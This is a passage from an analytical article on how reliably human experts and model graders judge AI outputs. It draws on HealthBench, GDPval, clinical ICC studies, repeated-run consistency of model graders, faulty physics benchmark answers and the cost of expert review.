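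Neither figure corrects for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and ordinal alpha are designed for ordered scores. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, experts choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Under those assumptions, the experts agreed 20.8 points more often than chance and the model grader 15.7 points. The five-point gap is a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance, a much larger share than it is of their raw 70.8% agreement.

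Experts agreed less often when grading stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. Some of the fall would happen even if experts judged just as well, because chance agreement falls too. Two experts who each pick the human's work at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of comparisons, but on only 50% if they pick it half the time. Raw agreement should therefore be lowest when a model and a professional are evenly matched, and it could rise again once models usually win. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so it was already close to an even match.

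Later work has reused the GDPval tasks and the formula. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a newer model grader compared AI work with professionals' work on these tasks and matched human experts on 23 of 32 decisions (72%) about whether the AI's work was at least as good. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so this is no evidence of improvement over the earlier 65.7%.

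*MKA* (2026) applies the same formula to human graders who decided whether a piece of professional work passed or failed each criterion on a list. They agreed 99.8% of the time. Chance agreement was only about 58%, so the mix of passes and failures can't explain the result. Experts can evidently agree almost perfectly on whether work meets a narrow requirement, though they often disagree about which of two whole pieces is better.

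Experts can disagree on broad judgements even in a technical field. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), ten experts compared key steps in chemical syntheses proposed by an AI system with steps from the published literature. Agreement (alpha) was 0.24 for strategic value, 0.23 for feasibility and 0.13 for elegance. On every quality they rated, at least one expert's scores favoured the opposite side from the pooled result, so relying on that expert alone would have reversed the panel's conclusion.

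### Why small clinical studies report 0.95 and above

Some clinical studies report far better agreement. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored 900 AI answers about oral cancer, with an ICC of 0.959 for accuracy. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored 360 AI responses to patient cases, with an ICC of 0.972. These results don't establish that the five doctors were far more consistent than the 186 on HealthBench.

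Vollmer and colleagues' 0.959 is for the average of three graders' scores. Converted to a single grader, it is 0.959 / (3 − 2 × 0.959) = 0.89. The drop is larger when agreement is weaker, as two other studies with four graders each show. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) covers chatbots' replies to a user whose delusions grow over time, and *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) covers school counselling experts' ratings of counselling sessions.

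| What the graders scored | Graders | ICC of their average | ICC of one grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues) | 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of oral cancer answers (Vollmer and colleagues) | 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Clarity of the same answers | 3 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Recognition of delusions (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*) | 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
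| Recommendations in the same replies | 4 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Helpfulness of counselling sessions (*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*) | 4 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

Averaging explains only part of the gap. If we treat HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 as the reliability of one physician, the average of three physicians would have a reliability of about 0.63, still far below 0.96. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues' figure of 0.97 is for a single grader, with no averaging.

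**The range of quality.** An ICC depends strongly on how much the outputs differ, as Vollmer and colleagues' results show. Their specialists' ICC was much lower for clarity than for accuracy because the answers differed less in clarity. Nearly all the answers were clear, and the six systems' average clarity scores all lay between 4.76 and 4.92 out of 5. Average accuracy scores ran from 2.54 to 3.80, and accuracy also varied widely from answer to answer. The published standard deviations imply that the specialists were at least as close to one another on clarity, with one specialist's typical error roughly 0.3 points for clarity and 0.4 for accuracy.

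The delusions study contains a more extreme case. The graders agreed most about four chatbots that never moved beyond the first stage of recognising that something was wrong, yet alpha for these chatbots was close to zero or negative. In the German counselling study, pairs of experts were within one point of each other 97% of the time for one group of sessions and 94% for another, but alpha was 0.52 for the first group and 0.24 for the second. The paper attributes the lower alpha to the narrower range of quality in the second group.

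The physicians in Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues' study graded responses that varied very widely in quality. Average scores ranged from 9.5 out of 24 for one model working in Polish to 19.3 for GPT-5. The physicians gave identical scores to 235 of the 360 responses, and most of their differences were of one or two points. If they made errors of the same size on responses from similar models, with a standard deviation in true quality of only 2 points, their ICC would be about 0.8, which is still good but no longer near-perfect agreement.

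In both studies where doctors graded AI answers, they had an answer key. Vollmer and colleagues' specialists saw a reference answer drawn from the German guideline beside each AI answer. The two physicians in the other study had a scoring sheet for each case that listed the plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the tests needed to confirm it. Much of their work was therefore matching a response to a list, which is easier to do consistently than judging an open-ended answer from general knowledge. The health assistant's team could write such keys for a sample review with a fixed set of questions, but not for every new question from a patient.

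**Shared training.** Members of small panels often know one another or learn the standard together. Vollmer and colleagues' specialists jointly assessed ten pilot answers and discussed their differences before they began grading. This is sensible calibration, but the resulting ICC is weak evidence of how a surgeon from outside the group would score the same answers. None of these studies measured how much shared training added to agreement. Shared training does not always produce high agreement. The German experts with an alpha of 0.24 had long worked from a shared rating practice.

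In Vollmer and colleagues' second round of scoring, a high ICC may have hidden a bias that the graders shared. The researchers removed the citations from a set of answers, had the same specialists score them, and asked the specialists to guess which answers came from systems with access to the guideline. The specialists were right 98.5% of the time, so the blinding had failed. One such system's average accuracy score rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, which the researchers consider consistent with an effect of the specialists' expectations. The second round's ICC was 0.965, so the specialists seem to have shifted their scores together. Vollmer and colleagues sensibly did not base their main conclusions on these scores.

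### Agreement differs by criterion

A single agreement figure for a whole rubric can hide large differences between its criteria. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three communication experts to rate 200 text conversations in which one person supported another. The experts answered 21 questions drawn from four rating schemes. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

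| What the experts judged | Weighted kappa across the three pairs |
|---|---|
| Whether the supporter explored the person's experiences and feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| How much practical advice the supporter gave | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| How far the supporter showed understanding by paraphrasing | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| How far the supporter dismissed the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| How easy the responses were to understand | 0.11 to 0.41 |

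The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer what the supporter meant or how the other person would feel. Agreement on ease of understanding may instead have been low because nearly all the responses were easy to read, which would leave little variation to agree about, as with clarity in the oral cancer study.

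The supporters were people, so these results apply to AI outputs only by analogy. The three experts were also among the paper's authors, and one had trained with another, which could have raised agreement. But they had only a brief introduction to each scheme, and Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound on what trained coders could reach.

Asking graders more questions does not necessarily produce more information. In one scheme, experts answered nine questions about how far a response would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted, cared for and so on. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was fairly good, but their answers to eight of the nine questions overlapped so heavily that the questions hardly measured separate things. The nine kappas may therefore reflect agreement on a single overall impression.

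Wherever possible, the health assistant's review form should replace "Is this reply safe?" with questions about the text, such as "Does the reply mention that both products may contain paracetamol?" and "Does it give a daily limit?" Clinicians could probably agree on these almost as well as the graders in *MKA* did on theirs. The form also needs an open question about any other danger, to catch faults that nobody foresaw, but the team should expect much weaker agreement on it. HealthBench's 51% agreement on "not met" is a reasonable planning figure until the team has its own data, though it may be optimistic because the HealthBench physicians had a stated criterion to judge against.

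### Lenient definitions and pass marks

Researchers can also raise measured agreement by defining it loosely. For *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five graders each ranked six AI answers to health questions from best to worst. Two graders counted as agreeing on an answer if their ranks for it differed by at most one. Most of the resulting kappas were between 0.61 and 0.80, which the paper calls substantial on the Landis and Koch scale. But two people ranking at random would agree 44% of the time under this definition, and only 17% of the time if they had to give exactly the same rank. Kappas based on this definition are therefore not comparable with those for exact agreement, even when both are labelled "substantial".

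*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share across the field could be higher or lower. The paper proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. By these standards, the VERA-MH clinicians' 0.77 is high enough for scoring a chatbot's safety but too low for deciding its release. HealthBench's figure of about 0.36 would fall below all three minimums.

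Minimum values like these encourage teams to measure agreement, but they are a poor pass mark on their own because a team can reach them without improving its graders. For example, adding enough absurdly bad replies to the test batch to raise the variance between replies from 4 to 16 would raise the invented clinicians' reliability from 0.50 to 0.80. Anyone who sets a minimum should therefore also fix the mix of outputs used to test graders, and require agreement on rejections as well. For the health assistant, the batch should include many replies close to the line between weak and unacceptable, where a single clinician's decision is most likely to determine what the patient reads.

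## Why expert grades vary, and whether machine graders are steadier

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. A team that wants less disagreement could remove its harshest graders, rewrite vague criteria or give graders more information. Which of these is worth paying for depends on what causes the disagreement.

### What the HealthBench variance figures mean

Borgohain and Mariathas modeled the variance in physicians' "met" or "not met" grades. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of it, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the residual, which neither explains, for 81.8%. The researchers interpret the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

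This overstates the noise because the model has no term for the individual case (one response paired with one criterion). If one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the difference becomes part of the residual, even though the physicians were supposed to detect such differences.

The disagreement rate allows a rough correction:

1. Count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0. The squared difference between two physicians' grades is then 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so it averages 0.225. That average is twice the variance the two physicians do not share, which is therefore about 0.113.
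2. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. About 64% of it is unshared. The other 36% is shared, which matches the kappa of about 0.36.
3. Two physicians who grade the same case have only the criterion and the case itself in common. The criterion supplies 16 points of the shared 36%, which leaves about 21 for real differences between cases (after rounding).
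4. Severity supplies 2 points of the unshared 64%, which leaves about 61 for noise.

| Source of variation | Published model | With real case differences separated |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Real differences between cases | Part of the residual | 21% |
| Physicians' severity | 2.4% | 2% |
| Noise | Part of the residual | 61% |

So about a quarter of the residual is real. Noise is still by far the largest component, though "noise" here includes reasoned differences of opinion as well as carelessness.

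The first two rows are less certain than the last two. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician being stricter on some criteria than on others, about half of the criterion's share moved to the pairings of physician and criterion. The share for real case differences might then be nearer 29%, and the criterion's share nearer 8%. The noise estimate would not change, because it comes from the disagreement rate.

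Borgohain and Mariathas compare two figures that measure different things, which could mislead readers about how bad the problem is. Their 2.4% describes how far clinicians differ in severity, while the ICC of 0.43 that Bedi and colleagues found in another medical evaluation describes how far clinicians agree. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that yes-or-no grading may explain the gap. But HealthBench's counterpart to 0.43 is about 0.36, so the two groups of clinicians agreed to a fairly similar extent.

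### Harsh graders matter less than missing context

Seven of the 186 physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Even a perfect correction for how severely all the physicians grade would remove just 0.0043 of variance from each one's grades, lowering disagreement from 22.5% to about 21.6%.

Missing information has a much stronger association with disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some left out context or used ambiguous wording, which a further question could resolve. Others raised a point on which medicine itself is uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases from these prompts:

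| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree. These odds are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 for prompts with missing information and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 for prompts with no uncertainty, so they are about 2.55 times as high when information is missing.

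Suppose a patient asks the health assistant whether they can take a cold-and-flu sachet, without mentioning their weight, their liver or what else they take. One clinician assumes a healthy adult and grades the reply as strong, while another assumes a patient with liver disease and grades it as unacceptable. The two may have the same medical knowledge, and adding a sentence about the patient could resolve their disagreement.

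The paper plays this finding down because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in which cases physicians dispute, but that percentage is a poor guide to the possible benefit of better information. Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of the 8,526 cases. If better information lowered the third group's rate to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall to 13.3%. That drop of nearly six points is about a hundred times the drop from removing the seven unusual physicians.

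Six points is optimistic, however, because nobody supplied the missing information and measured the result. Prompts that lack context may also differ in other ways, and the comparison does not adjust for which criteria physicians applied to them. Some of the difference may come from the criteria about seeking context, on which physicians disagreed most.

The null result for medical uncertainty is also narrow, because physicians judged only whether a response met a stated criterion. They can agree that a response admits the evidence is mixed without agreeing on the best treatment. A grader who must decide whether advice is safe has to take a position on that evidence. The interval is also compatible with odds up to 25% higher.

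A team could test the idea with little extra work by adding a short patient description to a random half of its sample questions. The assistant must get the same description as the graders, or they would mark it down for ignoring liver disease it was never told about. If a question leaves the information out on purpose, the instructions can tell graders to judge whether the reply asked for it. In pre-release review, the clinician can ask the patient for any missing details.

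### Borderline responses and a partly circular result

Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. This is plausible, but some of the pattern follows from how they measured quality. They defined a response's quality as the share of physicians' grades that were "met", then used it to predict disagreement among the same grades.

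Suppose two physicians each grade a response on ten criteria. If 19 of their 20 grades are "met", they disagreed on exactly one criterion. If only 10 are "met", they could have disagreed on all ten. A middling score therefore allows more disagreement than a high score, regardless of the response's content.

Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledged this and repeated the analysis, leaving the case they were predicting out of the quality score. The share of variation explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Some of the remaining link may still come from how the score is calculated, because it includes other grades of the same response.

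The evidence that physicians agree about clearly bad responses is weaker. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of grades were "met", but on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half were. That lowest group mixes borderline responses with terrible ones, so it can't show that physicians agree about the terrible ones. A team therefore can't assume that graders will agree on dangerous replies.

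Attempts to predict which replies clinicians will dispute, so that only those get a second opinion, have not worked so far. A model that used features such as response length and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

### Experts who grade the same thing twice

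No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the 61% noise cannot be separated into stable differences between physicians and inconsistency in each physician's own grading. Having the same physician grade a case again would reduce only the inconsistency.

Medicine has better evidence, from images and tissue samples, on how well experts agree with their own earlier readings. Jackson and colleagues had pathologists reread breast biopsies months after their first diagnosis, and *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* gives the results. For breast ultrasound, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* reports this agreement for the final category that two readers gave each lump, and *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports it for descriptions of features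 such as shape and margin.

| What experts read again | Agreement with their own earlier reading |
|---|---|
| Biopsy: invasive cancer | 92% |
| Biopsy: cancer cells confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
| Biopsy: abnormal cells that are not cancer (atypia) | 53% |
| Ultrasound: final category | Kappa 0.64 and 0.83 |
| Ultrasound: features, one month apart | Kappa 0.77 |
| Ultrasound: features, two months apart | Kappa 0.66 |
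| Ultrasound: features, three months apart | Kappa 0.56 |

When pathologists who had diagnosed atypia reviewed the same tissue again, they repeated the diagnosis only about half the time. They were much more consistent on invasive cancer. An expert's consistency depends heavily on the case, so a single figure for doctors' consistency would mean little.

The last three rows compare only three readings, and both of the lower figures involve the third reading. A single unusual session could therefore have produced the apparent decline in consistency over time.

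Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% for atypia to suggest that physicians' inconsistency with their own earlier grades might make up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench residual. That would be 16% to 33% of the total variance, and a physician who regraded the cases would change about 6% to 12% of the grades. This is only a guess, since atypia was the hardest of the three diagnoses and judging a written reply is a different task from making a diagnosis.

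The health assistant's team could measure the real figure by having clinicians grade the same replies twice. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes a good design for this. Pathologists read 48 skin samples, from harmless to invasive, then read the same glass slides again at least eight months later, when it would be hard to remember their first answers. Having a clinician grade 50 old replies a second time would cost $1,000.

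For yes-or-no decisions, the share of unshared variance that comes from changes within a person is the rate at which clinicians disagree with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other. If a typical clinician changes 9% of her decisions and differs from colleagues on 22.5%, that share is 9 / 22.5 = 40%. The other 60% comes from stable differences between clinicians.

### Order, fatigue and time pressure

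A clinician may become laxer towards the end of a shift, or grade a mediocre reply generously because the one before it was terrible. Either effect would make that clinician's grades less consistent. The rereading figures above combine these effects with every other reason a grader might change a grade, so they don't measure any one effect separately.

If every clinician grades the batch in the same order, order effects can raise agreement. They all reach the last replies tired, and they all see the same mediocre reply right after the same terrible one, so their grades shift together and kappa does not fall. Giving each clinician a different random order prevents this without extra grading, and allows a fair comparison of early and late grades.

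Fatigue is harder to detect because the important mistakes are failures to catch dangerous replies, which are rare. The hidden checks proposed earlier, which use planted unacceptable replies, would help. Suppose clinicians catch 90% of the planted replies in the first half of a shift and 80% in the second. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 200 planted replies in each half, or about four months if ten clinicians each see ten planted replies a month.

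Timing records alone cannot show how time pressure affects reviews. Clinicians spend longer on difficult replies, so slow reviews may contain more errors even if rushing makes reviews worse. A fair test would assign time limits at random, using replies that have already been scored and that no patient is waiting for.

### Deference to a model's suggestions

In *From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026), people picked the four cited works they thought had contributed most to each of 50 research papers. They then saw four works that a model ranked highly and said whether they would change their choice. In about 78% of cases, they would have added at least one of the model's suggestions. In about 21%, they said they had overlooked an important work.

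The model clearly helped in some cases, but the gap between 78% and 21% raises the possibility that people often adopted a suggestion without having missed anything important. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that anchoring, where a suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it, may explain some of the changes. The study had no comparison group that saw plausible but wrong suggestions. Such a group would have helped to separate the effect of good advice from mere influence.

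A clinician who sees that a model grader has called a reply safe may read it less critically. If she enters her own grade first, the team keeps an independent judgement and can still show her the model's objections afterwards. By recording her grades before and after she sees the objections, the team can also measure how often she changes her mind. Planting errors in the model's advice would show how often she changes a correct grade to a wrong one.

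### Are model graders more consistent?

A model grader can give the same output a different score on a second run, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly downloadable models three times each with identical instructions. The models judged whether news summaries were consistent with their articles and which of two chatbots had handled a conversation better.

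| Model grader | Alpha across runs, summaries | Alpha across runs, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61% of the chatbot comparisons. On the summaries, taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

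The obvious fix is to turn off the random choice of words, so that the model gives the same verdict each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this reduces accuracy, but the drop was 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs. A better objection is that it hides the model's uncertainty without reducing it. If a reply would have passed in two runs out of three, a single repeatable verdict does not show that it was a close call.

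Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *SWE Atlas*. Their model grader, Claude Opus 4.5, checked 30 answers to questions about software against a total of 510 criteria, and did so five times. It reached the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of the criteria, so its verdict changed on only about four.

The newer model is probably part of the reason, but so is the task. For each SWE Atlas criterion, the grader checked whether an answer contained one particular thing, while in the chatbot comparison the grader gave an overall preference. People are also far more consistent on narrow questions, as the 99.8% agreement between the human graders in *MKA* suggests. Comparing a model using a checklist with a clinician making a broad judgement would therefore show the effect of the checklist more than any difference between the graders.

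A fair comparison has people and a model repeat the same task. Ebrahimi and colleagues had people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each divide the credit for the same 50 papers among the papers' sections, twice.

| Agreement between first and second scoring | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two rankings of sections | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Same section ranked first | 74% | 92% |
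| Average total difference in credit (lower is steadier) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The model was steadier than the people on every measure, though the people were fairly consistent too. This is good evidence that machine graders are steadier on one task, but judging which part of a paper matters most is very different from spotting an unsafe dose. Ebrahimi and colleagues also caution that the model's consistency does not make it more accurate.

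People can grade very consistently with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people graded 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's grades was 0.97. The paper concludes that when model graders disagreed substantially with them, human inconsistency was unlikely to be the main reason.

### A steady grader can be steadily wrong

A model grader that does not notice a missing daily limit for paracetamol will probably miss it in the next run as well. Repeating the run reduces noise but leaves that bias untouched. Suppose clinicians and a model score replies from 0 to 10, with these invented errors:

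| Grader | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error, one score | Mean squared error, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 |
| Model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65 |

One run of the model is closer to the truth than one clinician's grade. But the average of four clinicians' grades is closer than the average of any number of model runs, because averaging removes most of the clinicians' error but leaves most of the model's. If the clinicians shared a larger bias, like the one about peanuts, the model's average could be closer instead.

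Using different models would help only where their biases differ. Raghavendra and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,306 items and found kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 between them, well below the 0.98 between repeated runs of one model. Each model seems to have a slightly different standard, so they recommend keeping the model grader at one version and comparing systems only on scores from that version. A team that upgrades its model grader in March shouldn't compare March's scores with February's until the new version has regraded some old replies.

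Developers sometimes defend a model grader by showing that it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the ICC was 0.47 for a jury of models and 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas think the jury's advantage probably reflects greater consistency rather than better judgement, and a simple calculation supports their caution. If independent errors limit two clinicians to a correlation of 0.43, a grader with no errors at all would correlate with each of them at about 0.66 (√0.43). When clinicians' grades are noisy, a model can therefore agree with a clinician as well as a second clinician does and still make many mistakes.

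### When the experts' answer is wrong

All these comparisons treat the experts' grade as the standard, but the experts may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several of them. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answers to those problems were right according to the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

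Faulty reference answers are common in physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of six tests in which physicists traced 308 errors to their causes.

| What the physicists found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer that the automatic grading rejected | 95 | 31% |
| Real mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

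In one rejected case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Other questions left out information a solver needed. One asked for an energy without saying which of two conventions to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

The 63% is a share of these errors, not of all the questions. On four of the six tests, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by one model had been marked wrong, and faults are more common among those questions. But faulty questions can also make up a large share of a whole test. The review removed 86 of the 202 questions (43%) in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% on the original set and 79% on the questions that remained.

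Clinicians often can't settle a dispute by redoing a calculation, as physicists can. A capable model's objection does not prove that a panel of doctors is wrong, but it is a good reason to look again. When a model grader gives a reason for rejecting a reply that the senior clinicians called strong, the team should check the reason against current guidelines before recording a model error. Whoever settles the dispute should see the two judgements without knowing which came from the model, so that the doctors' seniority and the model's reputation don't affect the decision.

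Checking only the disputes would miss errors that the clinicians and the model share. For example, both may have learned the old advice about peanuts. Ansari and colleagues started from rejected answers on four of the six physics tests, so on those tests they would have missed a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference. The health assistant's team should therefore also recheck a random sample of the replies on which everyone agreed.

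## What expert review costs and catches in practice

The ten minutes and $20 per review for the health assistant are assumptions. Published times for real reviews range from a few seconds for a reporter checking a summary of her own story to nearly two hours for a professional grading a report or spreadsheet. Records of what reviewers catch are rarer. The best come from breast screening, where later diagnoses show which cancers the radiologists missed.

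### The price of grading professional work

In GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI work with professionals' work, Patwardhan and colleagues used monitoring software to time the graders. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Doing the task from scratch took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361, so checking took about 27% as long as doing. (The task times are less certain, because they are experts' own estimates, which other experts then checked.)

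Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. At 109 minutes and $86 each, one model's comparisons would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Testing all seven models in the study would cost about $1.2 million.

The true cost could be lower than $86, because the 109 minutes is the average for an expert's first grading of a task, and grading the same task again is probably quicker. It could also be higher, because the $86 assumes the median wage in each occupation. The experts had 14 years' experience on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that such people usually cost more.

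Few teams could afford this for every new version of a system. They could use fewer graders per task, but two experts agreed on only about 71% of comparisons, so a single grader's choice is weak evidence of which output is better on any one task. Using fewer tasks is no better, since a model may happen to be good at the ones that remain.

### How review shrinks the savings from AI

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by letting a model try a task once, reviewing the result, and redoing the task if the result was not good enough:

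Expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, compared with 404 minutes for a professional, so it would have been 90 times as fast without review or repairs. Review adds 109 minutes. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time, and the calculation assumes that a professional does the whole task in the other 61% of cases. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which makes the full process 1.12 times as fast as a professional working alone.

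| Model | Win rate | Gain in speed | Gain in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Instant, free and always good enough (calculated) | 100% | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Trying the model saves time only if *wH* is greater than *M* + *R*, which on these figures means the model has to win more than about 28% of the time. GPT-4o won much less often than that, so professionals who tried it first would have taken longer than if they had done the work themselves.

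The last row matters more for today's models, which are much stronger than these. Even a model that never failed and took no time would make the work only 404 / 109 = 3.7 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each result. To go faster, a team has to make reviews quicker or review only some of the results.

The formula understates the speedup from using the models because it assumes that every output that loses to a professional's work must be redone, even if it was usable. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, and about half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", while about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only the bad or catastrophic outputs, they would redo about 18% of all outputs, and the speedup would be 2.2-fold instead of 1.12-fold.

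In another respect the formula is far too generous, because it assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures, or about 1.8% of all outputs, were "catastrophic", which included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

GPT-5 saves $54 per task in the formula. If reviewers miss one catastrophic output in ten, one gets through in about 550 tasks. By this rough calculation, the savings disappear if each missed output costs more than about $30,000, and a single injured patient could easily cost more than that. The comparison is slightly biased against the model because professionals working alone also make catastrophic mistakes, which the study did not count.

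Retrying does not necessarily solve the problem. The formula gives a 1.39-fold gain if a professional keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, but it assumes each attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If the model always succeeds on some tasks and never on others, the professional would keep reviewing bad attempts on the tasks it can't do. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues argue that later attempts should go better because people improve their instructions after each failure. Both effects are plausible, but the study didn't measure them.

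### Cheap graders compared with the experts' scores

To spend less on experts, a team could give some of the grading to non-experts or a model. Dev and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, measured the error and cost of both. Error here is the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. The model grader is GPT-4.1 with a single rubric.

| What was graded | Non-experts' error | Model's error | Cost of one non-expert | Cost of the model |
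|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 16% | 13% | $300 for 47 essays | $0.19 |
| Answers about biology techniques | 19% | 12% | $240 for 48 answers | $0.16 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Not tested | 10% | – | – |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | Not tested | 4% | – | – |

The non-expert graders were three administrative assistants for the essays and, for the biology answers, three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. They took four or five hours to do work that the model finished in 10 to 16 seconds. The model was significantly more accurate on the essays, but its lead on the biology answers was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. With only three people per task, the error rates could easily change in a larger study, but the 1,500-fold difference in cost is so large that almost no correction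 would eliminate it.

The standard for the biology answers was the average score of three biologists with doctorates. Nobody measured how far one biologist's score typically falls from the average of the other two, which a team would need to know before replacing one of them. The cost comparison also leaves out the experts' time, although their grades were needed to check the model.

When failures are rare, average error is as poor a guide to safety as percent agreement. A model grader could score every acceptable reply from the health assistant correctly, give every unacceptable one the top mark, and still have an average error of only 0.3% of the scale, far better than any figure in the table.

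### One radiologist or two

The strongest evidence on giving some cases more expert review than others comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The trial tested whether an AI system could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used AI risk scores from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists would read each examination in the AI group. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists saw the marks only after a first look without them. Radiologists always made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more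 tests. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

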